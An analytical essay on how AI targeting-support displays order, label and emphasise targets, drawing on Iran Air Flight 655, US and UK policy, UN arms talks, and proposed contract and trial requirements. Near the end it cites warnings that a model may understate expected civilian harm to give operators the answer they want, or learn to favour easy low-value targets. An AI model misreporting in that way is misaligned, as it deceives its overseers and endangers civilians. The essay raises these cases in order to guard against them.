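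Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that nobody can settle proportionality in advance with absolute numbers. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would decide with the information available at the time, and Dorsey thinks this judgement is meant to be difficult. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* identifies the same tension between fairly indeterminate law and software that needs clear parameters.

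Armies used numbers for this purpose before they used AI. Dorsey describes the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a superior. With a cut-off of three, an officer could approve B, C or E without asking but would have to refer A and D to a superior. Dorsey worries that officers treat such a figure as the answer to the legal question, and that software will encourage this by producing estimates faster.

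Shereshevsky, by contrast, suggests fixed thresholds as a remedy. When software has helped select a target, the law could presume a strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a set level. This is partly compatible with Dorsey's position, since Dorsey objects mainly to a number that makes approval easier and Shereshevsky's would make it harder. However, an officer could still misread a strict ceiling as permission for everything below it. Shereshevsky also warns that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

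Even without the formula, a commander who picks B over E accepts an extra expected death for a greater advantage. But the commander can consider who would die and what the strike is for, while a fixed w treats every death and every point of value alike. A display could leave room for that judgment by showing the weight at which a different target takes the lead. A line such as "B leads if one expected death counts for less than two points of value" prompts the commander to consider whether that condition holds for this strike, which a bare ranking doesn't.

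### Labels, countdowns and casualty figures

Even a feature that carries relevant information may not show how likely it is that the target is an enemy. Suppose the software labels the vehicle (D) a truck, and its confidence of 0.64 is the chance that this label is correct. If enemy forces operate half the trucks on that road, the chance that D is an enemy truck is only 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. Better image recognition could raise the confidence to 0.99, but the chance that D is an enemy truck would still be only about one half.

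Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. For the truck, somebody must decide what would make a truck a lawful target, determine whether this one meets that standard, and confirm that the truck on the screen is the one the evidence describes. One percentage can't represent all three steps, so a display should show the evidence for each separately. It should never label the software's score "target confidence" if the score measures only the resemblance to a truck.

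A countdown is relevant because it affects how much checking is feasible, but a shorter deadline doesn't make the truck any more likely to be military. A countdown also puts pressure on the commander to act, and Dorsey warns that time pressure can lead staff to skip verification entirely. The same red clock could mean that D is about to fire on a village, so people may die if the army waits, or that D will drive out of range and the army will lose an opportunity that may return tomorrow. It would be better to write "leaves the area in 10 minutes" and to add how long the remaining checks will take.

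The format of a casualty estimate also matters. B's expected toll of two deaths is 10 per cent of the people nearby if the designer counts the 20 residents of one street, but 0.5 per cent if the designer counts the 400 residents of the district. The expected toll is the same in both cases, so the percentage fails the part of the earlier test that requires emphasis to stay the same when only irrelevant features change.

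Colours can hide differences that bear on a strike. If green covers zero to two expected deaths, a target stays green when its expected toll rises from zero to two. Green also suggests that the harm is acceptable, which nobody can know from the number of deaths alone. Two deaths might be excessive for a strike on a truck full of blankets but not for one on a headquarters.

A plain number avoids both faults, but Dorsey warns that anchoring may keep a commander close to the software's first estimate even after new information arrives. A range shown with its assumptions would probably be the best of these options. "0 to 6 deaths, if the school is closed" takes longer to read than "2", but it shows the commander which fact to check.

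### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and several believed it was descending towards the ship.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's recordings to reconstruct the flight. The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked it at 9,200 feet when it was 22 nautical miles away, 11,230 feet at 16 miles, and 12,950 feet at 10 miles, when the ship fired its first missile.

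The crew's individual consoles showed the altitude in a small text read-out. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers relied on could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. To see from the numbers that the aircraft was climbing, somebody had to read the altitude on a console, remember it and compare it with the next reading.

The large screens could also show short labels, and an operator had labelled the airliner an F-14, so the shared display showed the mistaken conclusion without the altitude that counted against it. It also showed the 20-mile-wide civilian air corridor as a single line. The captain thought it unusual for an airliner to be three or four miles from the centre, although the aircraft was well inside the corridor.

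The F-14 label probably came from a mismatch between two displays. An operator selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that read identification signals stayed pointed near the airport as the airliner flew away. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor then checked the flight schedule and missed the airliner's entry. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this oversight partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

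The inquiry also corrects Kahn and colleagues, who wrote that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected its output. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It had recorded the altitude correctly, along with a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but military aircraft can transmit such codes too, so the crew had to judge for themselves whether the aircraft was civilian.

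Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this report alone led the captain to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

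A better screen might not have been enough. The officer who reported the descent had the correct altitude on his console, and so did the captain's air-warfare adviser, who testified that he had reacted to people he trusted instead of the data. The captain had set his large screen to follow the gunboats. Medical experts suggested that stress had led the crew to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. Fogarty also thought that somebody might have confused the altitude with the range, which was falling. An arrow marked "climbing" would have made that mistake less likely, but only if somebody looked at it.

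Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested marking aircraft there as ascending or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify its displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The military was investigating itself and punished nobody, so its opinions about blame deserve more caution than the recorded altitudes.

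The console read-out would pass both parts of the earlier test, since the number changed when the altitude changed and not otherwise. Yet the captain received correct altitudes only until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and was then wrongly told that it was descending. A display therefore has to bring the reason to the person who decides, in a form they can absorb in the time they have. Drawing on this and other air-defence failures, Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that operators need to understand the situation, how the system works and where it is weak, and to be able to scrutinise the machine. The captain's adviser had the means to check the report of a descent, but didn't use them in a noisy room with seconds left.

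### When people disagree about what is relevant

Everyone on the *Vincennes* would have agreed that altitude was relevant. In other cases, lawyers, commanders and allies disagree about which facts are relevant, and a designer can't satisfy them all.

When the Pentagon's manual on the law of war first appeared in 2015, for example, it rejected any legal duty to presume civilian status. The Pentagon reversed that position in 2023. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* questions whether the reversal was wise and examines whether the presumption is part of customary law. The 2023 update also added guidance on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. A designer who followed the manual in 2022 could reasonably have treated a lack of evidence differently from one who followed it in 2024, and two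 allies could differ in the same way at the same time.

A display can often avoid taking sides by showing the fact instead of a legal conclusion. "No evidence of military use for three weeks" is true whichever rule an officer has to apply. This doesn't work when the software has to apply the rule, for instance to decide whether B belongs among the verified targets. Showing the facts also doesn't settle which deaths to count. Lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must consider indirect harm, such as patients' deaths after a strike cuts a hospital's electricity. The display can give those deaths their own line, but a ranking must include them or leave them out.

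The people with legal responsibility for attacks should make these choices, rather than leaving them to a programmer's default settings. But approval from the chain of command isn't enough. Dorsey quotes an officer who told Abraham that the Israeli military allowed strikes expected to kill 20 civilians if the target had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. If the account is accurate, a display could match those orders perfectly and still give civilian lives far too little weight. The people near the target have no say in the settings, so law and ethics have to set limits that users can't waive.

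People may disagree about whether w should be 1, 3 or 5, but no weight from zero upwards can justify ranking A or D above E on military value and civilian deaths alone, because E has a higher military value than either and would probably kill fewer civilians. "Following the reasons" therefore involves more than following whichever side's opinions the designer adopts, although a sceptic might conclude otherwise.

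The dispute does limit the standard when the choice is between B and E. A lawyer who sets w at 3 and a commander who sets it at 1 may both be reasonable, and no test of the display can prove either wrong. Both would still reject alphabetical order as a reason to strike E, and the designer can show them that the weight determines which target comes first.

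## What designers of targeting tools should have to show

A designer can't prove that one expected death should cancel three points of military value, so it would be unfair to demand proof that a ranking is correct. But a ministry that buys targeting software can ask why a target comes first, what the list leaves out and whether officers notice when the facts change. Which of these it should insist on depends on the standard for a good display, and there are at least five candidates.

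### Five standards for one old report

The label on the command post (B) in the invented queue is based on a three-week-old report. Each standard would have the designer treat the report's age differently.

| Standard | What the designer does about B's old report |
|---|---|
| Approximate neutrality | Gives the date the same position and type size on every target's card |
| Best decisions | Shows or hides the date, whichever led to fewer mistakes in trials |
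| Reason-tracking | Puts the date beside the label and makes it more prominent as the report ages |
| Contestability | Adds a warning that the label depends on one old report, with a link to any newer evidence |
| Restraint | Moves B to a list of unverified targets until somebody checks the house |

The best argument for approximate neutrality is that it constrains designers. A firm that must use the same card format for every target has fewer ways to favour the strikes that make its product look effective, and an inspector can check the cards without knowing anything about the targets. The drawback is that a date from last month stands out no more than one from this morning.

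People who live near a target have good reason to prefer whichever display leads to the best decisions, because they care much more about whether the bomb hits the wrong house than about how the officer decided. But to apply this standard, researchers need to know which decisions were right. In a training file, they can establish who was in the vehicle, but they have no established answer to whether two deaths were excessive. After a real strike, an army may never learn whom it killed.

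This standard could also make the officer pointless. Suppose the software's labels are right in 92 of 100 test cases, while officers who read the files and sometimes overrule the software are right in 88. The display that yields the best decisions is then one that discourages officers from reading the files. An army that trusted those figures ought to ask openly whether it still wants an officer there, instead of keeping one who approves whatever appears. This objection weakens as the gap in accuracy between the software and the officers grows. If officers' own judgement led to 30 more wrong strikes in every 100, relying on that judgement would be very hard to justify to the people those strikes killed.

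Reason-tracking makes the emphasis depend on the facts for and against a strike. It still works when the facts change after the trials, whereas a display tuned to past results may not. But someone has to decide in advance which reasons count, and an officer may follow the emphasis without looking at the reason behind it.

The philosophers Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman argued in 2025 for contestability, the ability of the people who oversee a system to challenge its output. Designers provide it by supplying defeaters, information that gives the commander a reason to doubt or reject a recommendation. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a conclusion without showing that it is false, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that it is false. The crew of the *Vincennes* had neither on their shared screen. A note that the identification signal came from near the airport would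 have undercut the F-14 label, though the aircraft might still have been a fighter. A display of its rising altitude would have rebutted the report that it was descending.

Warnings lose their value if too many of them are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the software attaches a warning to 40 of them but also to 190 of the 950 that are right. Only 40 of the 230 warnings, about one in six, then point to a real mistake, and officers may learn to click past them. If the designer makes warnings rarer, so that they cover 25 wrong recommendations and 50 right ones, one in three is justified but half the mistakes carry no warning. Designers can only write warnings for the kinds of error they have thought of. A warning is also useless to an officer who has no time to check it or no authority to refuse the recommendation.

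A deliberate lean towards restraint has some support in the legal rule that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It also reflects the fact that nobody can undo a mistaken killing, while an army can often strike a missed target later. Suppose a mistaken strike is k times as bad as a missed opportunity, and p is the chance that the target is what the label describes. Leaving bystanders aside, a strike is worth making only if

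p > k / (1 + k)

If k is 1, the chance has to exceed 0.5, and all five targets in the queue qualify. If k is 3, it has to exceed 0.75, and only the rocket launcher (A), the radar (C) and the ammunition store (E) qualify. If k is 9, only A qualifies. The rule on doubt doesn't specify k, so a designer who builds in a lean has made another moral choice that somebody has to defend.

A display that favors restraint by requiring extra clicks can also lead to deaths, for example if it slows the officer down when the vehicle (D) is about to fire on a village. The extra clicks delay a well-founded strike as much as a bad one. The rule on doubt doesn't justify delaying the well-founded strike, because it no longer applies once staff have established that a building is a headquarters.

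Reason-tracking has the best support of the five, partly because it can incorporate the most convincing parts of the others. Defeaters are reasons against a strike or against believing a label, so a display that tracks reasons has to include them. Doubt about a target's status is a legal reason to hold back, and the display should show it as one. Neutral treatment is appropriate when no reason favors one target over another. Trials of how well officers decide are still necessary, because a display that tracks every reason but leads to more wrong strikes than an alternative is flawed.

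### What current rules require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) describes the January 2023 version as the first major update since 2012. The directive requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, but an officer may fully understand a list that puts the wrong target first.

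The directive also leaves out most of the software discussed here. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action for commanders. They attribute this omission to the presumption that such systems preserve human judgement because they only shape the use of force.

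That may change. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Tan was writing in July, so the deadline had passed by late October, but no new version appears to be public as of early December.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the update to cover decision support. Their proposals include a specific person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement, logs that an auditor can follow, and a mandatory legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". They also want operators to review each machine-generated target carefully at every stage. At ten minutes a target, one such review of 340 targets would take about 57 hours of officers' time. An army could staff that, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the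 software for.

None of these proposals deals with order or emphasis. The memo proposes human-readable traces of the model's reasoning, which could help an investigator understand why the software recommended B. But a trace wouldn't show that B was at the top of the screen in red, or that the operator had to click to see the date of its report.

Britain's defence ministry took a broader approach in 2024 with JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It covers AI across defence, so it avoids the gap in American policy on decision support, and it makes designated senior officers responsible for the ethical risks. It places duties mainly on organisations and projects, and a project team could meet them with many different screen designs.

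International talks have concentrated on weapons that act alone. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, has discussed these autonomous weapons for about a decade. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of that December, would have had states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", train their personnel, test weapons in realistic simulations and take steps against automation bias. It covered only autonomous weapons and had no provision on the order in which targets appear or on what a screen emphasises.

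The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines a change in the definition of these systems that could matter for decision support. Earlier drafts covered a weapon and components that were "functionally integrated" with it. The final text covers weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of engaging a target without human intervention. Read literally, this might include analytical software that is merely able to send a target to such a weapon. Software that ranks targets for a missile battery with an automatic mode might then count as part of a weapon system, even on days when an officer approves every launch. States party to Additional Protocol I would have to review its legality under article 36. The group's chair said the new wording means the same as the old, so the wider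 reading is far from settled.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the chair's summary of what states had agreed, including human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, and accountability. Austria complained that the final text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said that states should decide for themselves which forms of human control to use, which leaves little room for common rules on screen design.

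The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text overnight, replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removing a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but a single state can block them under the consensus rule.

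A ministry can put requirements in the contract without waiting for a treaty. At a side event in March, researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented work on buying military AI. The notice for the event from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify requirements for human-machine interaction and carry out legal reviews. If the ministry doesn't specify in the contract what comes first on the list, the programmer who writes the sorting code will decide.

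### What to put in the contract

The ministry could begin by requiring a written reason for each choice that affects what officers see first, see later or never see. For the invented queue, part of the document giving these reasons might look like this:

| Display choice | Stated reason | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.70 | Labels scored lower are wrong more than 30 times in 100 | The unit's intelligence chief |
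| Weight of 3 points per expected death | The commander's judgement for this campaign, with legal advice | The commander who set it |
| Report's date beside the label | An old report may no longer describe the building | The developer's head of design |
| Unanswered requests lapse | Nobody should die because an officer was busy | The ministry's programme manager |
| Equal scores appear in random order | No known reason favours either target | The developer's head of design |

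A written reason can be an excuse made up afterwards, so it has to imply something an inspector can check. If the firm states that red marks weak evidence, a target should turn red when the inspector replaces a fresh report with a stale one, and stay red when the inspector changes only the target's name. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of a fault that such checks would help expose. Software may learn to put low-value targets first because they are easy to confirm, although its overseers wanted the valuable ones. Officers would probably approve most of those recommendations, so the fault would not show in the approval rate, but checking the list against its stated reason would reveal it.

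Designers should also keep facts separate from value weights. Suppose B leads the queue on Monday with a score of 7 to E's 6, at a weight of one point per expected death. On Tuesday E leads. Staff may have learned that the command post mattered less than they had thought and cut its military value from 9 to 7, which lowers B's score to 5. Or somebody may have raised the weight to 3, which gives B a score of 3 and E a score of 4. An officer who sees only the new order can't tell whether it reflects new information or a changed weight. A display that lists the military value, the expected deaths and the weight separately, and marks any that changed since the last shift, would show the officer which it was.

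Exclusions should be visible too. A line above the queue could identify the missing target as well as counting it, for example "one target below the threshold: vehicle, 0.64, leaves in 10 minutes". On a longer list, the software could show how many targets each rule removed and name the few that came closest to inclusion. The officer should be able to open the other excluded targets. This takes space on the screen, and some officers will ignore it, but it gives those who want to question the selection information to start from.

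Officers should be able to re-sort the list in one step, and the display should show when a different sort order would put another target first. Few people re-sort a list that looks finished. A short note that E ranks first when targets of similar value are sorted by civilian deaths would give them a reason to. A commander who already wants to strike B may try one sort order after another until B comes first. No designer can prevent that entirely, but a record of the sort orders tried would help a later reviewer spot it.

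That record should preserve what was on the screen when the officer decided, including the order, the colours, the warnings, the software version and the files the officer opened. Investigators could reconstruct the altitude of Iran Air Flight 655 because the ship's system had recorded it. If future investigators have only the list of approved targets, they won't be able to establish whether an officer ignored the date of a report or never saw it. But officers who know that the software logs every click may open files just so the log shows they did, and an enemy who stole the logs would learn a lot about how the army chooses its targets.

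An update can change the list even when nothing in the world has changed. If a new version of the vision model scores B at 0.69 instead of 0.71, B falls below the threshold and drops off the list. After every update, the developer should run saved queues through the old and new versions and explain each difference. This needs no officers and could take minutes. Trials with people are more expensive, so it would be reasonable to repeat them only when the layout changes or when the saved queues show that many targets have moved on the list.

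Finally, a named person in a specific post should answer for each choice and have the power to change it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one accountable person for each engagement. That is necessary, but it could leave the officer who approves a strike answering for a threshold that somebody else set two years earlier. The officer should answer for approving the strike, and whoever set the threshold should answer for that.

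These duties concern how facts reach the commander, and they won't correct facts that are wrong at the source. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may give operators the answer they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. A display could show that figure exactly as the model produced it and still mislead everyone who relies on it.

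### Testing the order against the facts

A firm can meet all of these duties on paper and still produce a display that officers use badly. To check for this, researchers need to measure frame sensitivity, which is the change in approval when only the order of the list changes, and reason sensitivity, which is the change in approval when only a relevant fact changes. A good display should keep frame sensitivity small and reason sensitivity large.

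Suppose researchers recruit 1,560 officers and assign them at random to four groups of 390. Every officer sees the five-target queue once and decides whether to approve a strike on the ammunition store. E comes first in the queue for two groups and last for the other two. In one group of each pair, the file lists one expected civilian death. In the other, a school has reopened next door and the file lists four.

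The researchers truthfully tell everyone that a computer chose the order at random. A target's rank then carries no information about the target, so officers have no good reason to respond to the rank.

Here are some invented results.

| Share who approve a strike on E | E listed first | E listed last | Frame sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| School closed, 1 expected death | 72% | 66% | 6 points |
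| School open, 4 expected deaths | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Reason sensitivity | 17 points | 21 points | |

On average, the order moved approval by 8 points and the school moved it by 19. The officers responded more to the children than to the layout, which is encouraging, but 8 points is still a large shift when the order gives no reason to change a decision. Over 1,000 similar recommendations, it would amount to 80 strikes. The school also seems to have mattered slightly less when E was at the top (17 points, compared with 21 otherwise), but the trial is too small to show whether that difference is real.

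The group size comes from a standard formula. To detect a shift between two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). For a shift from 45 to 55 per cent, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 people in each group. Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

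A firm might run a smaller trial, find no significant difference and announce that its layout has no effect. The ministry shouldn't accept this, because the firm should have to show that any effect is small. Even with 390 people in each group and a measured difference of zero, the true effect could plausibly be as large as 7 points in either direction. To rule out an effect of more than 5 points, the firm would need about 770 people in each group if the measured difference were zero, and more otherwise.

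Measuring reason sensitivity exposes the officer who passes the earlier test of authorship by approving everything after 20 seconds. In this trial, that officer's frame sensitivity and reason sensitivity would both be zero. To catch officers who defer to the software, the researchers should leave its recommendation unchanged when they change the facts in the file. If the recommendation changed along with the facts, an officer who followed it blindly would seem to be responding to the school.

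It is harder to say how large reason sensitivity should be. Some officers may reasonably think E is worth striking even if four deaths are expected, so nobody can require approval to fall to zero. The researchers could include a few facts that leave no room for disagreement. Suppose the file on another target shows that the ammunition has gone and a clinic has moved in. If 70 per cent approved the strike before the change and 25 per cent still approve it afterwards, a quarter of the officers either missed the clinic or disregarded it. The trial should also include facts in favour of a strike, such as a new report that confirms a doubtful label, because a display that made officers refuse everything would be no use to the army.

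Some officers will forget or disbelieve the notice that the order is random. The researchers can ask about this at the end but should keep those officers in the main results. Real units also contain people who miss notices, and dropping them would spoil the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The notice also makes the trial different from ordinary work, where the order usually means something. The researchers would need a separate trial with the tool's usual order to find out whether officers give it too much weight.

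### Few officers, artificial conditions and secret results

Most units don't have 1,560 officers to spare. The 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting exercises with a cell of about 20. But each of those 20 could judge 40 different queues, with the order randomized each time. That would produce 800 decisions, about 400 for each position. At 72 seconds a decision, the session would take each officer 48 minutes.

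Every officer should see both arrangements. If ten officers saw only one and ten saw only the other, the caution of a few people in one group could be mistaken for an effect of the layout. When the same officer judges both, that caution affects both sides equally. However, the result describes only those 20 officers, who may also guess what the researchers are looking for by the thirtieth queue. Using students instead would allow a larger sample but might give the wrong answer, since West Point cadets and civilians of a similar age responded differently to the same bad advice about aircraft.

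Nobody dies in a simulation, and people who know they are being watched may read more carefully than usual, so a trial in a quiet room could make a display look safer than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing at the pace of a real operation and late in a shift, when an officer has already seen 200 recommendations. They shouldn't put false targets into live queues, because somebody might strike one.

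There may be an acceptable way to learn from real operations. When two targets have equal scores, the software has to list one first, and it could choose at random. After a few thousand ties, the record would show whether officers approved the upper target more often, much as California's ballot lottery showed how much being listed first helped candidates. This would be an experiment on people who can't consent to it, some of whom will die. The defence would be that one target has to come first anyway and that no known reason favours either. That defence would fail if the designer counted unequal targets as tied, for instance by rounding away a difference in expected deaths. A lawyer should approve the rule for ties before anybody uses it, and the unit should stop choosing at random once the record shows a clear effect.

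Armies will want to keep the results secret, and for good reason. If an enemy learned that approvals fall by 19 points when a school is open next door, it would have one more reason to park its launchers beside schools. But secrecy also protects a firm whose display failed, and the vendor has an interest in grading its own work generously. The full results should therefore go to an inspector with a security clearance who reports to neither the vendor nor the unit that uses the software. The ministry could still publish the method, the number of officers, the size of the order effect and the date of the last test, since these wouldn't help an enemy hide its launchers.
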